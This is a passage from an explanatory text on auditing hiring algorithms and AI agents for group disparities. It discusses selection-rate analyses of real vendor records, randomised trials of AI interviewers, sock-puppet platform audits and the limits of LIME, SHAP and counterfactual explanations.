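In these tests, the model plays a member of a group, whereas an agent serving a Native American user should do what that user wants. It may have no information about the user's race, and it may have emails and past instructions that show the user prefers online booking. The model's stereotypes might then have no effect, or they might influence its choices when the user hasn't stated a preference. A stereotype in the characters' written descriptions could also produce the same result in all three models, because a language model invented the characters' personalities and preferences and the other two models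 worked from the same descriptions.

Alexander and colleagues suggest how small assumptions might add up for a real user. An agent that expects someone to prefer informal channels might phone a clinic instead of booking online, or text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate. The user would then have fewer records to use in a dispute. Alexander and colleagues did not test this on a deployed agent.

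## Outcome records from systems in use

The tests described so far use cases that a researcher wrote or altered. An auditor can also study what a system did to the people who really went through it. She obtains the records of past decisions, sorts them by job, stage and demographic group, and works out a selection rate for each combination. For group $g$ at stage $k$ of the hiring process for job $j$,

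$$s_{g,j,k} = \frac{\text{members of } g \text{ who passed stage } k \text{ for job } j}{\text{members of } g \text{ who reached it}}$$

The impact ratios calculated from these rates reflect everything that affects decisions in practice, such as the employer's cut-offs and human reviewers' choices.

Sorting by job matters because, as in the earlier example of doctors and nurses, pooled figures can hide a gap:

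| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Job 2 | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but the pooled rates are equal at 60%.

Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose 20% of applicants for one job succeed and 60% for another, with the same rates for women and men. If 80 of 100 women apply for the first job, 80 of 100 men apply for the second, and everyone else applies for the other job, 28% of the women and 52% of the men succeed. The pooled ratio of women's success rate to men's is 0.54 only because women applied more often for the job that was harder to get.

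### The pymetrics records

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor whose software screened job applicants through online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each position, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in that role from that of random people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored 0.5 or more, and employers probably rejected most of the others without looking at them.

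The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The systems were game-based classifiers, which give one score per application, not language-model agents.

Pooled across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest of these ratios is 0.90, so the vendor passes. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position that had enough applicants of known race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, and they corrected for the large number of tests:

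| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to the positions left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-favoured group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward. Gaps between men and women were much rarer. After correction, 17 positions had adverse impact on women and one on men.

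Grouping the results by occupation instead of position would have hidden most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, even though one in six positions had adverse impact on them.

A paired test that swapped names could not have found these gaps, because the classifiers saw only how people played. The vendor had also tried to remove group differences from each model before using it. The records don't show whether employers would have done better without the tool, because the study has no figures for how the same employers would have chosen on their own. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary for general readers, nevertheless claims that such tools "increase racial bias".

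The records also lack the race of about 60% of applicants, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted adverse impact, because they had to leave out positions with too few applicants of known race. The missing data can also make the measured selection rates too high or too low. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply, but the records show the group of only 200 from each. If half of those 200 succeed in both groups, the measured ratio of selection rates is 1. If 60% of the other 300 succeed in one group and 40% in the other, the true rates are 56% and 44%, and the true ratio is 0.79.

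### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use one vendor, the same person may fail everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection. Some of it would happen by chance, so they compared the observed rate with the rate to expect if the positions decided independently. For someone who applies to $k$ positions with selection rates $s_1, \dots, s_k$, that baseline is

$$P(\text{rejected by all } k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-s_j)$$

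On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications. If four positions each rejected applicants independently at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected every time, but 10% of the people who applied to four positions received no recommendation. Among those who applied to ten, 4% received none, though this was only about 21 of 522 people. At every number of applications, the share of people who received no recommendation was higher than the researchers' baseline, which used each position's own selection rate.

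Part of the reason is that positions at different companies shared 42 of the models, and that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant for most of a year.

Bommasani and colleagues also calculated systemic rejection in the field experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications that found a penalty for distinctively Black names. The rate matched the baseline, and they suggest that the excess may be distinctive to centralised screening. But the fictitious CVs were about equally attractive by design, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Suppose half of all applicants have an 80% chance at each employer and the other half have a 40% chance. The average chance is 60%, so the baseline for four applications is 2.6%. The actual rate of systemic rejection is 6.6%, even though the four employers screen separately. Because their study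 had no independent measure of ability, it cannot separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of some applicants being weaker.

To see whether applying more widely would help applicants, the researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of them through 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 people. Each received recommendations from at least 52 models.

Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers drew positions at random from a narrower set for each person. This set contained the models that had assessed the person and any others that shared an applicant with those models. A person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. Even then, a recommendation would only mean that a human recruiter reviewed the application.

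This simulation relies on the classifiers always giving the same answer to the same input. With a language-model agent, an auditor would have to run each application several times and estimate the chance of rejection.

### Seven stages in Barcelona

Galdón-Clavell, of the auditing firm Eticas, followed candidates through the seven stages of Barcelona's public employment service, where human analysts search the TalentClue platform. The audit covers about 497,000 entries, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

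Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An audit of the overall selection rate, such as New York City's Local Law 144 requires, would have found no problem. But the shortlisting rates differed by type of vacancy:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
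| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The gap also varied with age. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men reached a shortlist, while the rates for women and men aged 16 to 25 were much closer.

The parity at the end of the process is less reassuring than it looks because the service doesn't systematically collect outcomes, so its count of people hired is probably incomplete. The significance tests also call for caution because they count someone considered for 30 vacancies as 30 separate people.

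Galdón-Clavell describes the mix of candidates, the platform's filtering and the analysts' choices as possible sources of the gaps, but the records cannot separate their effects. They contain nothing about skills or experience, so men and women on the same list may have differed in ways that mattered for the job. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the service kept no record of who used those filters or which search words they chose, and the vendor had withheld its matching logic from the service.

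The service shortlisted candidates with higher education about 40% less often than those who had only finished secondary school, perhaps because many vacancies were for junior posts. More women than men had higher education, so passing over overqualified candidates would also have lowered women's shortlisting rates without anyone considering sex.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting also became less common for everyone, falling from about 18% to 9%, which shrinks any gap measured in points. If those overall rates lie midway between the men's and the women's, the impact ratio still rose from about 0.69 to 0.87, so lower rates do not fully explain the improvement. An audit of either year alone would have given a misleading picture of the period. Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends continuous monitoring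 supported by independent evaluators, though an auditing firm has a commercial interest in that recommendation.

Some findings rest on very few cases. Non-binary candidates reached a shortlist in 3.5% of 285 entries, compared with 11.9% for men, and none went forward to an employer. But only about 0.5% of entries for Spanish candidates went forward, so equal treatment would have produced only one or two such cases.

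### Comparing recruiters with software

A gap in a system's decisions is easier to judge when compared with the gap people produce in the same job. Kaya and Bogers (2026) made this comparison in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, using 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software ranked 100 candidates by how well their CVs matched the advertisement. Recruiters could look through this list before searching the database themselves, or ignore it. The software took no action beyond recommending candidates.

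The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's, counting everyone with a searchable CV:

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Recommender alone, counting only its top choices | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations first | 0.85 |

Differences between occupations don't account for the whole gap. When the researchers compared the candidates contacted with the CVs available in the same job category, men were over-represented in 85% of the 87 categories.

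Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produce the fairest lists. The evidence that recruiters chose more evenly than the recommender is fairly strong, but the advantage of combining them is less certain because recruiters decided for themselves when to use the recommendations, often according to the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The recommender's top choices were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters looked at them (0.71, against 0.70 overall), which suggests that those vacancies differed from the start.

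Jobindex had stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021, and had removed names and photos from search results, so that recruiters would not take gender into account. The auditors therefore lacked the gender data they needed and inferred it from first names. This worked very well when they tested it on users whose gender they knew, but gave no answer for 5.5% of them. First names are a much weaker guide to race or disability, so an employer that deletes those details to prevent bias may make the bias impossible to measure.

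### Randomised trials of AI interviewers

Random assignment solves the problem Kaya and Bogers faced, because it makes the people in each condition alike on average. Researchers have used it to study language-model agents that conduct job interviews.

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 40,103 of 67,056 applications to an interview with a voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and let the remaining applicants choose between the two. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and adapted its follow-up questions to the answers. In every condition, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer.

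Among applicants assigned to the voice agent, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. Applicants assigned to the agent were also 17% more likely to start the job and still hold it a month later. Jabarian and Henkel add in the 2026 version of their paper that the workers hired were no less productive. These results cover all applicants together, so they don't show whether the agent narrowed or widened gaps between groups.

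The same design could answer that question. An auditor would compare the gap between women's and men's offer rates under each kind of interviewer:

$$D = (s_{W,\text{AI}} - s_{M,\text{AI}}) - (s_{W,\text{human}} - s_{M,\text{human}})$$

A $D$ of zero would mean that changing the interviewer did not change the gap. Even this large trial would estimate $D$ only roughly. If 60% of applicants in each condition were women, as in the trial as a whole, chance alone could shift $D$ by about 1.2 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the agent's entire effect on offers.

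In the trial's survey of applicants, 3.30% of respondents interviewed by the agent reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a person. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cites this as a sign that the agents avoided some biases. But the survey measures only what applicants perceived, and just 14% of those invited completed it. Applicants also can't know whether the agent asked someone else easier questions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, makes the general point that favourable reactions from applicants don't prove equal outcomes.

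An interviewer can also affect groups indirectly. The recruiters in the trial gave more weight to the language test when the agent had conducted the interview. If two groups' test scores differ, that change alone could alter their offer rates, even if the agent treated everyone alike. Technical difficulties, which the voice agent had in 7% of interviews, could also alter offer rates. Comparing how often they occurred across accents would show whether some applicants were affected more than others.

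PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

### Whether the decisions were right

A selection rate shows who got through but not who deserved to. Records of later performance help only in part, because they cover only the people hired. Suppose an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and 80% of each group do well. Nothing in these figures looks unfair to the women it hired. What matters is how the rejected applicants would have done:

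| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Hired and did well | 40 | 24 |
| Rejected but would have done well | 5 | 35 |
| Share of good candidates rejected | 11% | 59% |

The employer never sees the second row. If its two numbers were swapped, the hiring records would be the same, but the employer would have rejected 47% of the good men and 17% of the good women.

An independent judge can supply part of the missing information. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, studied a language-model interviewer built by micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the authors work. In one experiment, 1,108 candidates for technical jobs completed an AI interview, and random assignment determined whether the recruiter considering them saw the resulting report. A hiring manager who didn't know about the experiment then interviewed everyone on the shortlists.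 Of the candidates chosen with the help of the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen from CVs alone.

This is good evidence that the report helped recruiters find people the manager would approve. It doesn't show that those people would do the job better, and a manager's approval can be biased. With only 140 people shortlisted, the experiment was also too small for useful comparisons between demographic groups.

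Applicants' later careers can also be used to check a hiring tool's scores. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The tool gave women and under-represented minorities higher scores than the recruiters did, and its scores were at least twice as good at predicting applicants' success in the job market a year later. However, most Fortune 100 companies use this tool. If some of the employers who later considered these applicants also used it, the tool would have influenced the outcomes used to check it.

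### People who left no record

Selection rates include only people who reached the stage being measured. In a second experiment, Aka and colleagues invited 25,536 applicants for a junior programming job to an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. About 75% did not complete it, and women dropped out slightly more often than men, by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Because only about a quarter of applicants finished, this difference gives an impact ratio of roughly 0.94. Recruiters could still shortlist applicants who dropped out, but they didn't consider them. An auditor whose records began with completed interviews would not see these dropouts.

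Avery and colleagues show that an interview's format can affect which applicants continue. They randomly assigned about 3,300 applicants for technology jobs in the US to a live online interview, a recorded one with no interviewer present, or no interview. Compared with no interview, the live format reduced the share who continued by 17 percentage points and the recorded format by 45. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. A follow-up experiment suggested that people saw the recorded format as less fair and expected more competition.

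The same study found that the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher in shortlists based on the AI tool's scores than in shortlists based on the recruiters' scores. Someone who had only the tool's records would conclude that it helped women, and would miss the women the recorded interview had put off.

Comparing the applicants with an outside population can reveal that a group is missing. Galdón-Clavell did this in Barcelona and found that the data included no one aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The comparison does not show at what point they went missing. They may never have registered, the analysts' searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

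### Running accounts on a live platform

Companies often refuse to share outcome records, but outside auditors can sometimes produce their own. They open several accounts on a platform, which researchers call sock puppets, and give them different ages or genders. Each account follows the same script, and the auditors record what the platform shows it. This method suits audits of how a system treats its users. For example, auditors could make the same requests to a shopping assistant from each account and compare the products and prices it offers.

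Platforms also respond to what users do, which makes the comparison harder. If the account of a supposed 55-year-old follows a different script from that of a 25-year-old, a difference in results could come from either the age or the script. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, define the effect of a visible signal, such as age, as

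$$\Delta_\pi(s_1, s_0) = E[Y \mid S=s_1, \pi] - E[Y \mid S=s_0, \pi]$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $s_0$ and $s_1$ are two values of the signal, and $\pi$ is the rule that governs the account's behaviour. The rule has to be the same on both sides. The accounts' actions may still diverge, because each account reacts to what the platform shows it, and that divergence is part of the effect.

Morosini and colleagues used AI agents as a tool to audit the recommendation algorithm of the social network X. They had a language model operate 1,120 accounts for 24 days after the US election of November 2024, because simple scripts, such as liking every tenth post, don't resemble real use. They wrote 14 personas with different backgrounds and political views, and ran 80 accounts with each. Some accounts gave the platform the persona's own details, while others gave a different age, gender or location.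 The model read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

On average across all personas, changing an account's age, gender or location had almost no effect on how much toxic, political or partisan content it received. Individual personas did show statistically significant effects, but these went in different directions and largely cancelled out, as the gaps did in the two-job example. There were about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, so roughly half of them may be false alarms, and the experiment can't show which ones.

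The realism of such an audit depends on the language model. If it plays a retired conservative as a stereotype, X may respond to the account differently than it would to real retired conservatives. A platform might also recognise automated accounts and treat them differently. Records of real users avoid both problems, but in those records age, gender and behaviour vary together.

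## Explanations computed from inputs and outputs

Outcome records can show that a system turned down one group more often than another, but not why it turned down a particular person. Several methods try to explain individual decisions without looking inside the system. An analyst varies parts of the input, records how the output changes, and summarizes the results in a few numbers or a sentence. Researchers designed these methods for classifiers and scoring tools, not for agents.

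### Local surrogate models

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces a complicated system with a simple one that only has to be accurate near the case in question. To explain the score of a job applicant with file $x$, an analyst takes these steps:

1. She makes many altered copies $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of the file, for example by changing the years of experience or leaving out words of the CV.
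2. She obtains the system's score $f(z_i)$ for each copy.
3. She fits a linear model to the scores, giving more weight $\pi(z_i)$ to copies that resemble the original:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(z_i)\big(f(z_i)-b-w^\top z_i\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The coefficients $w$ are the explanation, and the term with $\lambda$ keeps them small. A large positive coefficient for experience means that, among files like this one, more experience goes with a higher score.

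The result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose a system gives 80 points to applicants with at least five years' experience and 40 to everyone else, and the applicant has two years. If the copies change her experience by at most a year, they all score 40 and experience gets a coefficient of zero. If they range from no experience to ten years, the coefficient is positive. With a language model, the analyst also needs enough copies to average out the variation in scores between identical calls.

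### Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for sharing credit. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) illustrate the rule in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* with a 100-seat parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a vote together and none can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third, despite the difference in seats.

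In SHAP, the features of a file take the place of the parties. Let $v(S)$ be the system's average output when it knows only the features in the set $S$. With $d$ features in all, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $j$ becomes known, and the fraction averages this change over every order in which the features could become known. Suppose the average applicant scores 40. Knowing only this applicant's experience raises the expected score to 60, and knowing only her certificate raises it to 50. With both known, she scores 90.

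| Which feature becomes known first | Contribution of experience | Contribution of certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 60 − 40 = 20 | 90 − 60 = 30 |
| Certificate | 90 − 50 = 40 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 20 |

The two values add up to 50, the difference between her score and the average. Shapley values always add up in this way. They also give equal credit to features that contribute equally and no credit to a feature that never changes the output. If two systems' outputs are combined in a weighted sum, their Shapley values combine with the same weights. No other way of dividing the credit has all these properties.

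A real system usually needs a value for every feature, so the analyst has to fill in the ones she wants to hide. Interventional SHAP draws those values from the whole pool of applicants, while conditional SHAP draws them only from applicants who share the known feature values. The two methods can give different explanations when features are correlated.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "with three more years' experience, you would have reached the shortlist". If $c(x)$ is the decision on file $x$, the ideal version looks for the smallest such change:

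$$\min_{u}\ \lVert u\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad c(x+u)\neq c(x)$$

Unlike counterfactual fairness, this method needs no causal model, because the analyst edits the input directly. But she must decide how to measure the size of a change, for example whether an extra year of experience counts as a bigger change than an extra certificate. Different measures can lead to different advice for the same applicant.

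### Proxies

An auditor can't rule out racial bias by checking that these explanations give race no weight, because an agent can use a proxy for race. Suppose half of a city's applicants are white and half are Black, and 80% of the white applicants but only 20% of the Black applicants live in the north. An agent that shortlists all applicants with a northern postcode and no others never uses race, but it selects 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.25.

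For a Black applicant from the south, the average output is 0.5 (half of all applicants reach the shortlist) and hers is 0. SHAP divides the difference of −0.5 as follows:

| Method | Race | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | −0.50 |
| Conditional SHAP | −0.15 | −0.35 |

The zero in the first row is correct, because changing her race but not her postcode would not have changed the decision. LIME would also give race no weight if the analyst varied race and postcode separately, and a counterfactual explanation would list moving north as a way to change the decision. A paired test that changed only her name would find no difference either. None of these results shows that the agent treats racial groups equally overall.

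Conditional SHAP gives race a score of −0.15 because knowing that an applicant is Black makes a southern postcode more likely. Race would get the same score if the job legally required someone to live in the north, so the score doesn't show whether the use of postcode is justified. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier proofs that conditional SHAP can give large scores to features that a model ignores. An auditor needs the selection rates for each group to find the disparity.

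An auditor can also look for the proxy itself by ranking features by their average importance across all applicants and checking whether postcode comes near the top. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that such rankings are unstable when two features carry nearly the same information. One kind of model they studied builds many small decision trees in sequence. If postcode and income are almost interchangeable, whichever one the first tree uses is assigned most of the importance, and retraining with a different random seed can reverse the order. When the two features are also about equally important, an audit of a single trained model will rank postcode above income about half the time. They checked their proofs by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

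It is less clear how different two features must be to avoid the problem. In two of the paper's simulations, the features had a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differed by 0.2, but the rankings flipped 48% of the time in one and never in the other.

The theorem concerns retraining, so two auditors who examine the same trained model will get the same ranking, apart from sampling error, and that ranking can describe the model correctly. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which would show postcode and income as tied. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it can't replace a test of the particular model an employer uses.

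### Why the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had seen methods disagree about the same prediction, for example about which features mattered most or whether a past bankruptcy counted for or against a loan.

The researchers then compared six methods on conventional classifiers, not language-model agents. One classifier was a neural network trained to predict, from seven facts about a defendant, the risk label given by COMPAS, a tool that US courts use. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of those facts were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more on a classifier of news articles, which had many more features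 because each word counted as one. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses reported either using an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

Explanations can disagree and all be accurate if they answer different questions. In the earlier example of a five-year threshold, consider an applicant with two years of experience. LIME with close copies gives her experience no weight, because one more year wouldn't help her. If half of all applicants have five years or more, the average score is 60, and SHAP gives her experience −20 because she scores 40. The counterfactual explanation is that she needs three more years. All three are accurate, but an applicant who sees only one could easily misread it.

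SHAP scores can also conflict with the everyday meaning of relevance. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, a 2024 paper, proves that an irrelevant feature can get a non-zero score and that a relevant one can get zero. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to some minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision. For example, an agent might shortlist anyone with a certificate or a reference, when half the applicants have a certificate and, independently, half have a reference. If an applicant has only a certificate, her missing reference is irrelevant because the certificate is enough. SHAP still gives the missing reference a score of −0.125, because applicants without a reference are shortlisted less often on average.

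*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. People can also manipulate a system or its explanations to make biased decisions look fair.

### When attribution is no better than guessing

Applicants often want to know what they could change, but a positive SHAP value for experience doesn't show that more experience would help. Suppose two systems use only experience, both give an average score of 50, and both give 60 to an applicant with five years. For six years, the first gives 65 and the second gives 55. SHAP attributes +10 to her experience in both systems, although another year would raise her score in the first and lower it in the second.

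Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem applies under four conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output for some baseline, such as the training data.
- The method is linear, meaning that if a system simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
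- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's, and the baseline includes cases outside the range that the question is about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any way under consideration near the applicant and follow simple straight-line segments elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks can do this.

SHAP meets the first two conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the actual input. Suppose someone must decide from the scores alone whether a model behaves in way A or way B near the applicant. Let specificity be the lowest probability of correctly recognising any model that behaves in way A, and sensitivity the same for way B. Then

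$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Even a coin toss reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. The proof constructs two models in which the feature has the same score, but which behave in opposite ways near the applicant, as in the experience example.

This worst-case result shows that no rule for reading the scores works for every model, but a rule could still work for most models that people train in practice. The researchers therefore also looked at typical cases. In a family of very simple curves with a random coefficient, the score had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit applications. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as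 well as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

One reply is that explanations work when the system is simple. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions on other cases that the original decision alone leaves possible. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when the recipient knows that the depth has a limit. A deep tree can change its output within a tiny region, so no finite number of explanations reveals anything certain about other cases.

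Counterfactual explanations are more informative if the change is the smallest possible, because anyone who differs from the applicant by less than that must get the same decision. Practical search methods can't guarantee finding the smallest change. Günther and colleagues suggest giving recipients more information, such as how quickly the system's output can change. Their theory covers only tabular data, and it counts only what a recipient can rule out with certainty, so an explanation that makes some behaviour merely unlikely can be useful without meeting their definition.

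The other reply, from Bilodeau and colleagues themselves, is to ask a precise question and test it directly. An analyst can find out whether another year of experience would help by adding a year to the file and running the system again. Testing many features together takes far more runs. The researchers estimate that for ten features, and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. The same formula gives about five runs for one feature. These figures assume that identical inputs always give identical outputs, so a language model would need more runs.

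### What a sequence adds

An accurate explanation of an agent's last decision can omit the reason someone lost out. Suppose the recruiting agent first searches for candidates near the office and then ranks the people it finds by their qualifications. If the search finds 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, and the agent shortlists half of the people it finds from each group, it shortlists 40% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 overall. An explanation of the ranking would give all the weight to qualifications and none to address. That is correct for the ranking, which leads to the same shortlisting rate for both groups, but the whole disparity comes from the search.

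The same gap can make a counterfactual explanation false. A candidate in group 2 whom the search missed might ask for an explanation, as some laws allow. If the deployer ran her file through the ranking step, it might conclude that one more certificate would have put her on the shortlist, when in fact the search would have missed her even with the certificate.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that explanation methods built for single predictions are inadequate for agents, because small early errors can affect every later step.

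An analyst could try to attribute the final result to the inputs at every step, but the number of subsets to test doubles with each added input. Ten features have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, subsets. If the agent sees ten features at each of five steps, there are 50 inputs and $2^{50}$ subsets, about 1.1 quadrillion. Testing them all at a thousand runs a second would take more than 35,000 years. Explaining the five steps separately requires only 5,120 subsets, but leaves out the influence of each step on the next.

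Sampling the subsets reduces the computation but leaves a more basic problem. If the analyst hides the office address at the first step, the agent searches the whole city and gets a different set of files, so the files it would otherwise have read at the second step are no longer there to hide or reveal. Putting the old files back would create an impossible situation, as it would when replaying a log. If she lets the new run continue instead, the score for the address includes everything that followed from the different search, and she can no longer treat the later files as separate inputs with fixed values.

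### Shapley values in reinforcement learning

The most precise definitions of attribution for agents come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. The agents in this research observe a fixed list of features and are not language models. Beechey and colleagues distinguish between explaining an agent's behaviour (why it chose an action), its outcomes (why it can expect a certain total reward) and predictions of those outcomes.

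For behaviour, the quantity that the features share is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. When the agent knows only the features in $C$, this becomes

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

Here $\pi(s',a)$ is the agent's usual probability of taking action $a$ in state $s'$, and $p^\pi$ weights the states that share the known features by how often the agent visits them. For outcomes, the agent chooses without the hidden features in state $s$, then sees all features again in every later state and collects rewards as usual.

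Attributing an agent's choice of action can give very different results from attributing its performance. If an agent searches one database by day and another by night, and both contain the same people, the time of day fully determines its action but has no effect on the outcome. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), the earlier conference version of this work, likewise reported that attributing an agent's performance gave insight that attributing its choice of action could not.

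An outcome explanation of the recruiting agent's first step could in principle reveal the effect of searching near the office. The analyst would have to define the outcome as a candidate's chance of reaching the shortlist, since the agent's own reward might depend only on whether the recruiter was satisfied. She would also need to check for information that appears in more than one state. The method hides a feature in only one state, so if the office address appears again at the next step, the agent can still use it, and the explanation will understate the address's total influence.

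Calculating Shapley values exactly requires summing over all states for each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ features. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the work by training neural networks to predict the values. One network learns how the agent would act with some features missing, and another learns to divide the credit among the features. To explain outcomes, they train one network that takes both the state and the subset as inputs, because calculating each combination separately would mean solving a new learning problem every time. They prove that the behaviour explanations would be exact if the networks were flexible enough and training found the best solution, but only for states the agent visits.

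Applying this to a language-model agent would be difficult. The agent's state can be thousands of words long and may never occur twice, which leaves little data for estimating what the agent would do given only part of the text. The analyst would first have to group the text into a manageable number of features, and the explanation would depend on the grouping.

### A comparison using agent benchmarks

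In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula and colleagues compared attribution with a method that looks for faults in an agent's logs. They first tested attribution on classifiers that sorted job advertisements into IT and other work. They altered the advertisements slightly and measured how well the new rankings of important words matched the original ones. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for logistic regression, a simple linear method, and 0.61 for a neural network. The abstract gives only the higher figure as evidence that attribution is stable. Stability also doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful to the classifier, since an explanation that listed the same words for every advertisement would be perfectly stable.

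They then examined agents on two benchmarks. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent built on o4-mini handled 50 customer requests, such as changing or cancelling a booking. In AssistantBench, an agent built on GPT-4.1 attempted 33 research tasks on the web. Another language model, GPT-5, read the log of each run and flagged six types of fault. The table shows how often it flagged each one:

| Fault | Airline, failed runs | Airline, successful runs | Web, failed runs | Web, successful runs |
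|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the current state | 53% | 19% | 45% | 50% |
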